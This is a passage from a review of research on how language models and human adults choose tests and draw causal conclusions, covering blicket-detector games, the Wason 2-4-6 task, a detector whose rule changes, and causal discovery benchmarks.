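The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the smaller QwQ and Gemma 3. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers tried three versions of the instructions and several ways of asking the other models to think before moving. They ran at least 16 games with each combination. Their main comparison uses each model's best combination, which slightly overstates the models' performance.

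Two simple programs served as baselines for the language models. One moved objects at random and guessed the answers. The other, the InfoGain Oracle, was the ideal tester and identified the blickets every time under both rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule.

The record of moves shows how many explanations each player had ruled out by the end. The table gives the average for the eight-object game, which starts with 512 explanations.

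| Player | Ruled out, OR machine | Ruled out, AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGain Oracle | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Random moves | 94.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.2% | 79.8% |

Even these high percentages leave many explanations open. Ruling out 92.4% of 512 explanations leaves about 40, and R1's 87.5% leaves about 65, roughly as many as random moves leave. The random program used all 32 moves, though, while the models could stop early. In the GPT-4o games that the researchers saved for a later test, the model stopped after about 19 moves on average under the AND rule, so it had moves left.

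### Bad tests or bad conclusions

Models that gained more information also gave more correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that information gain and accuracy ranked the results in exactly the same order. Accuracy was less strongly correlated with the number of different combinations tried (0.33), which suggests that the choice of combinations matters more than the number. However, each data point was one model with one prompt and one rule, and the analysis pooled the two rules. Models tended to gain less information and give more wrong answers on AND machines, so part of the correlation may come from the rule and not from the quality of the tests.

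GX-Chen and colleagues therefore ran a more direct experiment, in which the models did no testing. They saved the full records of games played by GPT-4o, by the oracle, by the random program and by a program that favoured the objects it had moved least, then gave these records to four models and asked which objects were blickets. If a model fails with its own evidence but succeeds with the oracle's, the problem was its choice of tests. If it still fails with the oracle's evidence, which leaves only one possible answer, it is drawing the wrong conclusion.

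On AND machines, all four models did better with the oracle's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor testing had caused some of the wrong answers. Only R1 came close to a perfect score with the oracle's records, so the other three also had trouble reasoning from good evidence. R1 could work out the answer from such evidence but was poor at collecting it. Even with complete evidence for both, GPT-4o was less accurate on AND machines than on OR machines.

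The oracle's AND records were also shorter, at about 13 moves compared with 19 for GPT-4o and 32 for the random program, so some of the improvement may come from having less text to keep track of. One published wrong answer from GPT-4o includes the false claim that an object had lit the machine on its own.

One of R1's mistakes shows how testing and reasoning affect each other. The objects were numbered 0 to 7, and 5 and 7 were the blickets on an AND machine. By R1's account, object 0 was already on the machine, and the player added the others in order. The light came on when the player added object 7, went off when the player removed it, and came on again when the player put it back. R1 concluded that 7 was a blicket and 5 was not.

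Under the OR rule that conclusion is right, because objects 0 to 6 together had not lit the machine. Under the AND rule, object 7 must be a blicket, but any of the other seven could be needed too, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of blickets. A player who considers only OR rules has nothing left to test, while one who also considers AND rules would start taking the other objects off to see whether the light goes out.

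### Do models reason like adults?

GX-Chen and colleagues call this preference for OR explanations a "disjunctive bias". To compare it with human judgement, they gave eight models a text version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. Even after evidence for the AND rule, most of the models seldom called an object a blicket if it had failed on its own, although that answer fits the rule. Adults answered much the same way, while four-year-olds usually recognised the AND rule. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that researchers found the same difference between children and adults in Peru, and also tested children in Head Start, a US programme for low-income families.

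The text version left out the step in which Lucas and colleagues asked people to turn the machine on. The models only had to identify which objects were blickets, so some may have learned the rule better than their answers suggest.

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models picked up the bias toward OR rules from text written by adults. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* gives some reason for doubt. It compared more than 20 models with people on problems in which two causes can produce one effect. Most models followed rules more strictly than people did, and they did not share two typical human errors, one of which is remaining too confident in one cause after learning that the other was present. The bias could still come from human text, but models evidently do not take on every human bias about causes.

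The comparison of exploration is weaker. In the three-object game, models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner on OR machines than on AND machines, while the children tested by Kosoy and colleagues explored both kinds about equally. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this difference as another sign of bias, but stopping sooner is sensible if the answer is already clear. The counts also measure different things, because a child could rearrange several objects before pressing the check mark, while a model moved only one object per step. In addition, the experimenter kept inviting the children to try something else.

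### Listing the explanations

If a model favours OR rules because it hardly considers anything else, making it consider more explanations should help. GX-Chen and colleagues tried this without retraining the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a list of different explanations, each as a short computer program that predicts whether the light will be on. For example, one program might say that the light is on when objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine.
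2. Ordinary code runs every program against all the results so far and removes those that made a wrong prediction.
3. The model sees the surviving explanations and chooses a move that should disprove some of them.
4. The code checks the list against the new result, and the cycle repeats. If no explanation survives, the model writes more.

Each explanation on the list counts equally, however unlikely the model would otherwise have rated it. At the end, the model answers the questions while its context contains the explanations that have not been ruled out.

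The researchers tried lists of 16, 32, 64 and 96 explanations in the eight-object game. Longer lists led to better tests and more correct answers. With enough explanations, accuracy on AND machines was no longer lower than on OR machines, and GPT-4o differed less in how it explored the two kinds.

This supports the idea that the model had been considering too few explanations, but the procedure also helped in other ways. The prompt told the model to consider only rules that need one blicket or all of them, in effect naming OR and AND. The code also compared explanations with the evidence, which GPT-4o had sometimes done badly. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test these forms of help separately, so a sentence naming both rules might have produced much of the gain.

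### Choosing, watching and proposing

In the studies where adults did poorly with AND rules, they watched someone else's demonstration. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults do better when they choose the tests. The team, which includes several researchers from the 2025 study, built an online game with four objects and called the hidden causes "nexioms" so that participants would not recognise the blicket task.

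The 306 adults were aged 22 to 35 and formed three groups of 102. Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine.

- **Active explorers** put any objects they liked on the machine, pressed a button to test them, and stopped when they wanted.
- **Passive observers** each watched the tests and results of one active explorer. This arrangement is a yoked control.
- **Passive proposers** suggested tests, but received the results of a matched explorer's tests instead of their own.

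Everyone then said which objects were nexioms. Only after that did the researchers describe the two possible rules and ask which one the machine followed. On AND machines, the groups gave these proportions of correct answers:

| Group | All objects correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Passive observers | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

A yoked control shows whether choosing tests helps beyond the evidence it produces. An explorer and the paired observer see the same results, so any difference between them must come from their roles. Markant and Gureckis used the same kind of control in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, an earlier study of how people learn categories, and found that the effect of choosing depended on the structure of the problem. Choosing may help because explorers can test whatever they are unsure about, while an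 observer with a different idea has to wait for a useful test.

The advantage of 69% over 45% in identifying the objects is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for the rule could be. The observers had much more evidence than participants in the older demonstrations, which deliberately left both rules possible. Samiei and colleagues attribute adults' earlier failures to having to watch, but the limited evidence in those studies probably contributed too.

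Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the learner then sees its result. But proposers did far worse than observers, who planned nothing. Proposers were right 12% of the time, which is about what guessing would produce. Someone guessing which of the four objects were nexioms would be right 6% of the time, or 17% if they always chose two. Proposers may have mistaken another person's result for the answer to their own test. The experiment shows that mismatched feedback is harmful, but it doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of that feedback.

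### Six models in the same game

Samiei and colleagues also had six language models play as active explorers. Each model played 24 games per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of nexioms. The table shows how often each player identified both the exact objects and the rule.

| Player | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
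| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both types of machine. On AND machines, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 40, according to a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test). The test treats the 24 games as independent, but each of the six machines appeared four times and the researchers had set the models to vary their replies as little as possible. GPT-5 was therefore at least comparable to these adults, and probably better.

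Samiei and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that models remain below "top humans" on AND machines. They define top humans as participants who got the full answer right, so the group has a perfect score by definition and no model could beat it. The definition also doesn't explain why the group contains only six people when 34 adults got the full answer right on AND machines. If the researchers picked those six partly for using few tests, comparing their efficiency with the models' is also circular.

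It is fairer to compare GPT-5 with all the adults who succeeded. On AND machines, those adults used 11.2 tests on average and the top humans used 8.5, while GPT-5 used 10.4 in its successful games. GPT-5 was therefore about as efficient as a typical successful adult, and it did not get its answers by trying all 16 combinations. A low number of tests does not show skill on its own, since o4-mini used only 7.5 on average in its successful games but succeeded in just six.

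Some of the adults who failed probably stopped too early. Adults overall averaged 9.6 tests on AND machines, so those who got the answer wrong averaged only about six.

Samiei and colleagues also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. They did not test this directly, because every model in the study was an active explorer. A direct test would need a yoked control, which keeps the evidence the same and changes only who chose it. They would have to give each model the record of another player's tests, as they did with the human observers, and compare its answers. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with saved records, in which models did better on AND machines with the oracle's tests than with GPT-4o's, but that experiment compared good evidence with worse evidence.

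### Are AND machines harder?

The two studies disagree about why AND machines cause more mistakes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the rule itself is no harder, because the oracle solved both kinds of machine in a similar number of moves (12.7 on average for AND and 14.6 for OR). Samiei and colleagues argue that AND machines take more evidence to work out. They point out that if A alone lights an OR machine, A is a blicket, but if A and B together light an AND machine, A or B alone might have been enough, or both might be needed.

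The three-object example from earlier shows that the answer depends on which test comes first. The learner knows that exactly two of the objects are blickets. The earlier plan, which starts by testing A alone, solves the three OR machines in two, two and three tests, and every AND machine in three.

Suppose the learner instead starts by testing B and C together. If the light stays off, the answer must be "A and B" or "A and C", and one more test shows which. If the light comes on, four explanations remain. Testing C alone splits them evenly, and a third test identifies the right one. This plan takes two tests for two of the AND machines, and three for the other AND machine and every OR machine. Starting with two objects favours AND machines by exactly as much as starting with one favours OR machines.

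The same symmetry holds for any number of objects. If the objects on an OR machine are swapped with those on the floor, an AND machine with the same blickets gives the opposite result to the original OR test. Putting objects one by one on an empty OR machine until the light comes on is therefore equivalent to taking them one by one off a full AND machine until it goes out. If a learner considers both rules equally likely and can arrange the objects freely, neither rule is harder than the other.

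In the four-object game, three well-chosen tests can prove either rule, even to a learner who doesn't know how many objects are blickets. If the rule is "A or B", the light comes on for A alone and for B alone, and stays off for C and D together. If the rule is "A and B", the light stays off for A, C and D together and for B, C and D together, and comes on for A and B together. The learner cannot know in advance which three tests will prove the rule.

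Samiei and colleagues found that adults usually tested single objects before moving on to pairs, and that GPT-5 behaved somewhat similarly. Starting with single objects suits OR machines, and would explain why both adults and GPT-5 needed more tests on AND machines. In GX-Chen and colleagues' game, most of the objects also start on the floor, which may be why random moves ruled out fewer explanations under the AND rule.

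Part of the models' difficulty in the 2025 study may therefore come from the starting position. GX-Chen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each model's progress with that of random moves, on a scale where 0 is as good as random and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o still scored 0.98 on OR machines and only 0.38 on AND machines. For the other three models, the differences were small compared with the variation between games, and GPT-4o-mini scored higher on AND machines. The results therefore show clearly that a bias affects the choice of tests mainly for GPT-4o. There is stronger evidence that the bias affects conclusions, because GPT-4o did worse on AND machines even with complete evidence.

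### What newer models change

GPT-5 gave 22 correct answers out of 24, which shows that a language model can explore and discover causes. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote that their results showed "a fundamental inability" of language models to do this, but their finding holds for the models they tested, not for language models as a class. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

Alderete and colleagues provide further evidence against a lasting bias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the objects and the rule in every game on ordinary AND and OR machines, even without the extra reasoning structure the researchers had built for it. The instructions named both rules, so the model did not have to come up with the AND rule. The games also had only three or five objects, and the limits of 50 and 75 actions left room for many wasted tests. The perfect score shows that the model can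 recognise an AND machine, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model chooses tests.

GPT-5 faced only four objects, and neither of the newer studies repeated the eight-object game that gave the earlier models the most trouble. All six models that Samiei and colleagues tested also did better on OR machines than on AND machines, although GPT-5 did so by only two games. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR machine but only a third of the AND machines, so at least one model still had the bias.

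Choosing tests may also remain harder for models than interpreting the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured the two skills separately in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a different game. A player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button favours red. Some buttons are unavailable on each turn, so the player sometimes has to choose a second-best option. The presses themselves earn nothing.

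Since the probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate that a perfect player would succeed 67.8% of the time. They could also calculate how often a perfect reasoner would have found the right button from the results of the presses a person or model had made. The difference between this second figure and 67.8% is the loss from poor testing, and any further drop to the player's actual score is the loss from poor conclusions.

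The 46 people who completed the study succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well. When allowed to reason at length, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Poorly chosen presses lowered every model's performance more than people's, and the difference was statistically clear in all but one of the conditions tested. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0.

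Reasoning can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-5. Without extended reasoning, the model chose buttons almost regardless of the earlier results. With it, the button the model pressed towards the end of a 15-round game had, on average, a 61% chance of being correct given the evidence so far, compared with 25% for a random press.

The best strategy in this game is always to press the available button that currently seems most likely to favour red. On a blicket detector, however, an agent learns nothing by repeating a favoured test once its result is certain. A model could therefore be good at one game and poor at the other, so Guiomar and colleagues' results do not contradict GPT-5's success with AND machines. But they show that a model can match people's overall score while choosing its evidence less well.

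## Do agents test their guesses against contrary evidence and changing rules?

A blicket detector with three objects has so few possible rules that a learner can eliminate them one at a time. In most problems, the learner has no complete list of explanations, only one or a few guesses, and needs tests that would expose a wrong guess. Researchers have recently given language models a well-known psychological task for studying this. They have also given an agent a blicket detector whose rule changes partway through.

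### A wrong guess that keeps passing

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. They announced a rule when they felt confident, and carried on if they were wrong. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

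One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. The experimenter said yes each time, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. The actual rule was only that the numbers increase, so no set that increased by two could have shown her mistake. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have, because it breaks her rule and the experimenter would still have said yes. She announced three more wrong rules, all about equal steps, before she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer.

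Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule. Wason checked each set against the reasons the student had written down. For every set that matched their reasons, the six tried an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted them, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists call the preference for matching evidence "confirmation bias".

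Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, object that a test the learner expects to succeed can still refute the guess. Whether it can depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table uses their examples, with the guess "increases by two".

| True rule | The guess is | Sets that fit the guess | Sets that break the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
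| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Cannot refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | Cannot refute it |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes and refutes it |

Wason deliberately chose a rule that makes the usual guesses too narrow. Klayman and Ha argue that trying cases that fit the guess is a sensible method in many other situations. They describe a version of the task in which the experimenter called sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". People solved this version more often, although they ran even fewer tests they expected to fail. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried examples of each.

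### Language models and the number game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar game. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the target. In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess, tests a set of numbers, and is told whether the set fits the target rule, but not whether its guess is right. A game counts as solved if the model states the correct rule at any point.

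To measure confirmation bias, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next test fitted the guess. They divided the number of tests that didn't fit the current guess by the number that did. A ratio below 1 means the tested model mostly tried sets that would get a yes if its guess were right.

The researchers count eleven models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. Each played 80 games.

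| Model | Games solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 35% | 0.32 |
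| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model tended to choose tests that fitted its guess. GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all with a first guess made before it had run any tests, so it never found a rule by testing.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first told the model to pick a feature of an example and test a set with the opposite feature. The second used the DAX and MED labels and asked the model to track both rules. Among the six models with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. The published figure of 56% is the average of these two results. Among the five models without reasoning, the first instruction raised success by 6 percentage points and the second lowered it by 6.

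Models with higher ratios generally solved more games, and the instructions usually raised the ratio, which suggests that contrary tests helped. But reasoning also raised success in all three Qwen3 models, while their ratios fell by more than half. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reduced confirmation bias cannot explain this improvement. More likely, reasoning improved the guesses. With reasoning, the models wrote over 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn instead of about eight, which gave them room to think of more rules and check them against earlier results.

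A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave the Qwen3 models, with reasoning, a list of twelve possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. The models had only four tests and five guesses, but solved 69% to 79% of games. These games are not directly comparable with the main ones, and guessing five different rules from the list would find the right one 42% of the time without any testing. Even so, the models did far better with a list and four tests than with no list and 45 tests.

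With the list, telling the models to consider opposites roughly doubled their ratios, but only the smallest model solved noticeably more games. Jhaveri and colleagues think the game was too easy for better testing to matter much. It's also possible that thinking about opposite features helped in the main game mainly by suggesting new rules. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of better testing.

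The ratio has the weakness that Klayman and Ha identified. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule. Some of the rules were narrow, such as "all prime numbers". If a game with that rule starts from 97, 67, 37 and the model guesses "descending numbers", testing 9, 6, 3 refutes the guess, because the numbers descend but are not all prime. The ratio would count this useful test as a sign of bias.

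Bertolazzi and colleagues built a game in which early guesses are usually too narrow. For example, a model might see the names of three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". It then has up to 20 turns to find the rule by proposing other sets of three words. Across 12 models, those that more often tested words fitting their guess tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of games and used such tests only 27% of the time. Contrary tests therefore seem to matter a lot when a guess is too narrow, because tests that fit the guess can't refute it.

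Models do respond to contrary evidence when someone gives it to them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models findings for and against scientific hypotheses, such as the claim that a drug increases a gene's activity. On average, every model became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting findings and less confident after refuting ones. A model that fails to look for contrary evidence may therefore still interpret it correctly when given it.

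### From numbers to blickets

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to consider opposites without being told to. They trained each model on tests it had chosen in the number game when it had been told to do so. They then gave the trained models a blicket game, which neither had seen in training. The game had four or eight objects and an AND, OR or "exactly one" rule.

After training, the larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved 77% of games, up from 57%. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, went from 32% to 34%, which could be chance. Telling the untrained larger model to consider opposites worked better than training it, raising its score to 86%.

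The models also attempted hard mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. The smaller model clearly improved, from 33% to 60% on one set of problems, while the larger model's gains could be chance. The larger model had less room to improve, but the results do not show that the same habit carries over to every task. The models were also told when their mathematics answers were wrong, so they did not have to look for contrary evidence.

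In the blicket game, the ratio compares tests the model predicts will leave the machine off with tests it predicts will light it. A higher ratio is not always better. Suppose the machine needs both A and B, but a model that is biased toward OR rules guesses "A or B". This guess is too broad, so the model can refute it by testing A alone, which it predicts will light the machine. The trained model's higher success rate is therefore better evidence of improvement than its higher ratio.

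### A detector whose rule changes

In all these games, the rule stays the same. Alderete and colleagues ran 1,085 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, many of them on a machine whose rule changed without warning. At first, it took two objects, say A and B, to light the machine. The rule changed after the agent had lit it a set number of times, usually three. The new rule required C alone in the easier version and C, D and E together in the harder one. The instructions described AND and OR rules but did not mention that the rule could change.

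The researchers compared the model on its own with two versions that had added structure:

- **A map of the task** divided the work into four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the answer. At each step the model saw its current stage, some advice and the stages it could move to.
- **Monitors** watched the model's progress. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored from 0 to 10 how well recent events matched a description written in advance. One description was of a rule that had worked several times and then stopped working. At a score of 6 or more, the monitor added a new stage to the map and sent the model a message: "The causal rule appears to have changed."

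The table shows what happened in the harder version, with 50 games for each agent.

| Outcome | Model alone | With map | With map and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly before the rule changed | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Never lit the machine after the change, and gave the old answer | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lit the machine after the change and found the new rule | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Lit the machine after the change but did not find the new rule | 8 | 2 | 2 |
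| Correct overall | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The map raised success from 73% to 94% in games where the agent lit the machine again after the change. Adding the monitors barely changed this rate further. They mainly reduced the number of games that ended with the old answer, from 14 to 3.

Even without the map, the model detected the rule change in many games. In all eight games that it got wrong after lighting the machine again, it answered that all five objects were blickets. Putting all five on the machine does light it, but the model still needed to take objects off to find out which ones mattered. The map therefore seems to have helped the model more with narrowing down the new rule than with detecting the change.

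With the map, the model explored more and so triggered the change more often, but it also gave the old answer more often, a problem the monitors partly fixed. In the easier version, the model alone was right in 87% of games, the model with the map in 77%, and the full system in 89%. When the change came after five successes instead of three, the model alone was right in all 50 games, mostly because it answered before the change, while the full system was right in 84%.

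Alderete and colleagues say that agents gave the old answer because they stopped before seeing any evidence of the change. But they sorted the games by how many times the machine had lit up, so an agent that saw A and B fail, never lit the machine another way and still answered "A and B" would be grouped with agents that stopped early. Some of these agents may therefore have ignored contrary evidence. This would also explain how the monitor helped them, since it was designed to respond to such failures.

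They also report that the monitor had always sent its message before the full system found a new rule, and they call the message necessary for adapting. But the model alone adapted in 22 games without it. The monitor and the model see the same failures, so the monitor will often send its message when the model was about to adapt anyway.

A larger problem is that the designers wrote the monitors with these changes in mind, so the message gives the model the idea it was supposed to reach. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their system selects from ideas written in advance and does not generate new ones. They did not test the simplest alternative, adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the rule might change. They also refined the structure over many rounds on the same kind of machine, with a single model, so it may work less well on other machines or with other models.

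Even a correct message from a monitor did not always help. On one machine, the correct pair of objects worked only 70% of the time. The model alone and the model with the map were both right in 77% of games, and the full system was right in 73%, although the monitor for chance had sent its message in 77% of them. An agent can know that chance is involved without knowing how often to repeat a test. A pair that works 70% of the time has a 9% chance of failing twice in a row, so an agent that rejects a pair after two failures will sometimes reject the right one.

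Another machine required the objects to be placed on it in a particular order. The full system succeeded in 30% of games and the model alone in 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. This machine also had its own monitor, and the map already included advice to vary the order.

### Eliminating guesses and thinking of new ones

When a machine's rule changes, the old combination stops working, so the agent sees contrary evidence just by repeating it. In the 2-4-6 task, however, a student who tests only sets that increase by two never gets a surprising answer. An agent could therefore do well on the changing machine and still be poor at finding out that a guess is too narrow.

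To find the right rule, a learner must also have thought of it. The information gain formula covers only the explanations in the learner's hypothesis space. A learner can eliminate all but one of these, calculate that no uncertainty remains, and still be wrong because the space never included the true explanation. Better tests help only if they produce a result that none of the included explanations can account for.

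Wason points out that a learner can refute a rule without having another to replace it. The learner can change a successful example so that it breaks the rule, then see whether it still gets a yes. A yes shows that the rule is wrong but not what the right one is. The student who tried 1, 4, 9 had written "any three numbers in order of magnitude" next to it, so she had already thought of the right rule when she ran the test.

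Models often fail at this step. In the word game, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that unsuccessful models often made the wrong kind of guess, such as that all the words started with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about spelling or other surface features in 92% of the games it lost. These guesses may not have caused the losses, since lost games last longer, which leaves more time for strange guesses, and a model may try spelling only after running out of better ideas. Even so, ruling out one spelling rule after another doesn't bring a model closer to a rule about meaning, such as "animals".

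*EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system designed to revise its explanations as well as eliminate them. It keeps several rival causal models, chooses interventions that distinguish between them, and revises the models as results come in. The monitors, by contrast, can suggest only what their designers wrote.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any added structure, provides the best evidence here that an agent can go beyond the explanations it was given. Nobody had told it that the rule could change, yet it found the new rule in 22 of the 37 games in which the rule changed. However, the new rule was still an AND rule, which the instructions had described. The model could also have learned the idea of changing rules from its training text, because psychologists have used tasks with changing rules since at least the 1940s. Alderete and colleagues propose a further test in which an agent plays several games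 with different objects and remembers the earlier games. If it began to detect changes sooner in later games, without a monitor written to detect them, it would have learned from its own experience that rules can change.

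## How do agents fare in harder experiments and real research?

Testing a blicket detector takes an agent only one move, and the machine nearly always responds reliably. In research, tests cost money, results vary by chance, and one cause often acts through another. Three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) from 2026 include some of these difficulties. Many agents experiment badly in two of them, but the best agent does better than human experts in the third.

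### Direct and indirect causes

Suppose an online shop wants to know what increases its sales. Each extra email leads to two more visits, and each visit leads to £3 of sales. Emails have no other effect. If the shop sends one more email and lets visits rise, sales rise by £6, which is the total effect of an email. If the shop could send the email while keeping visits fixed, sales would not change, so the email's direct effect is zero. Emails therefore cause sales only indirectly, through visits, which are a direct cause.

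The shop therefore has to hold visits fixed to find the direct causes, because changing the emails also changes visits. A test that lets visits vary can also hide a direct cause. If each email annoyed customers enough to lose £6 of sales, that loss would cancel out the sales gained from extra visits, and emails would seem to have no effect.

A shop with good records can find the direct effect of emails without an experiment by comparing customers who received different numbers of emails but made the same number of visits. This statistical adjustment works as long as the records include every variable that could distort the comparison.

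*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents larger problems of this kind. An agent has a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use more of it. In an experiment, the agent sets some variables to one group of values for half of a random sample and to another group for the other half. At the end, it has to name the direct causes of one outcome and estimate the strength of each. The variables have random strings as names, so an agent can't rely on what it has read about emails or sales.

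The researchers ran 6,727 games with 13 models from five companies. In 3,802 games, effects were linear, meaning each extra unit of a cause adds the same amount. In the other 2,925, the direct effects on the outcome could follow curves.

### Is the problem design or inference?

Liu and colleagues traced each error to the first step the agent failed to complete. They attributed 94.4% of the errors in linear games and 84.5% of those in nonlinear games to experimental design. In these cases the agent never experimented on the variable in question, experimented without holding the other variables fixed, or used too small a sample.

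The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidence they had collected themselves. It named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when given results from controlled experiments, and in 9 of the same 15 when given results that showed only total effects. A gap of five would arise by chance at least one time in 16, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the model's success with controlled experiments resembles the blicket game, where DeepSeek-R1 was nearly perfect with ideal evidence and poor at collecting its own.

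Liu and colleagues also report that in 80% of the linear games with saved data, the agent had collected enough observations to identify the causes by statistical adjustment. This seems to contradict the claim that design was the problem because the 94.4% figure counts only experiments as evidence. If an agent observed a variable but never experimented on it, the variable counts as untested, however much the observations could have revealed.

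To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran the adjustment on the data each agent had bought. When they credited the agents with this evidence, design accounted for 31.3% of errors, down from 94.0% in the games with saved data. In 65.0% of errors, the agent had the evidence but drew no answer from it. These figures favor the agents because they include credit for a calculation the agents never did.

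Both sets of figures are consistent with the same weakness. To separate direct from indirect effects, an agent has to identify a comparison that distinguishes them, then make it through an experiment or a calculation. These agents usually did neither, although Sonnet 4.6 could read the answer from a comparison that researchers had set up. Calling this a design problem is reasonable if design includes planning the analysis, but most of the errors did not come from a lack of data.

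The benchmark does not require experiments. On a set of 15 problems, a simple program that only made statistical adjustments to observational data found the exact causes in 296 of 300 runs, using a fifth of the usual budget. With that smaller budget, a program that ran controlled experiments succeeded in only 79 runs, and it needed the full budget to do as well as the first program. Running few controlled experiments could therefore be a sensible choice for an agent that analysed its observations properly. Experiments would matter more in a problem with unmeasured causes, because adjustment could give the wrong answer.

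Other research also suggests that models can draw the right conclusions from evidence but often don't. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, when given the evidence, modern reasoning models update probabilities exactly and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%. That study dates from April 2026, so it does not cover the newest models in the other two studies.

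### More money or better instructions

With a budget 125 times larger, the agent identified exactly the right causes in 78% of linear games, up from 17%. It used the larger budget to test more variables, but it still rarely ran controlled experiments. It ran none at the lower budgets, and at least one in only 15% of games at the highest. At the lowest budget, 90% of its errors involved variables it had never tested. It made only 16 errors at the highest budget, and 13 of them (81%) involved variables it had tested without holding the others fixed.

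Uncontrolled tests often work, which helps explain the higher score. In problems where no cause acts through another, a cause's total effect equals its direct effect. Uncontrolled tests accounted for 1% of errors in those problems, compared with 44% in problems with indirect causes.

Agents with four basic statistical tools did better on the smallest budget than agents without them did on the largest, because the tools made it easier to use cheap observations.

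Liu and colleagues also tried limiting how much an agent could buy at once. This raised exact answers from 21% to 64%, and the share of games with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven individuals per purchase, close to the 6.6 that a standard calculation gives for a reliable test, so the limit in effect set the agent's sample size.

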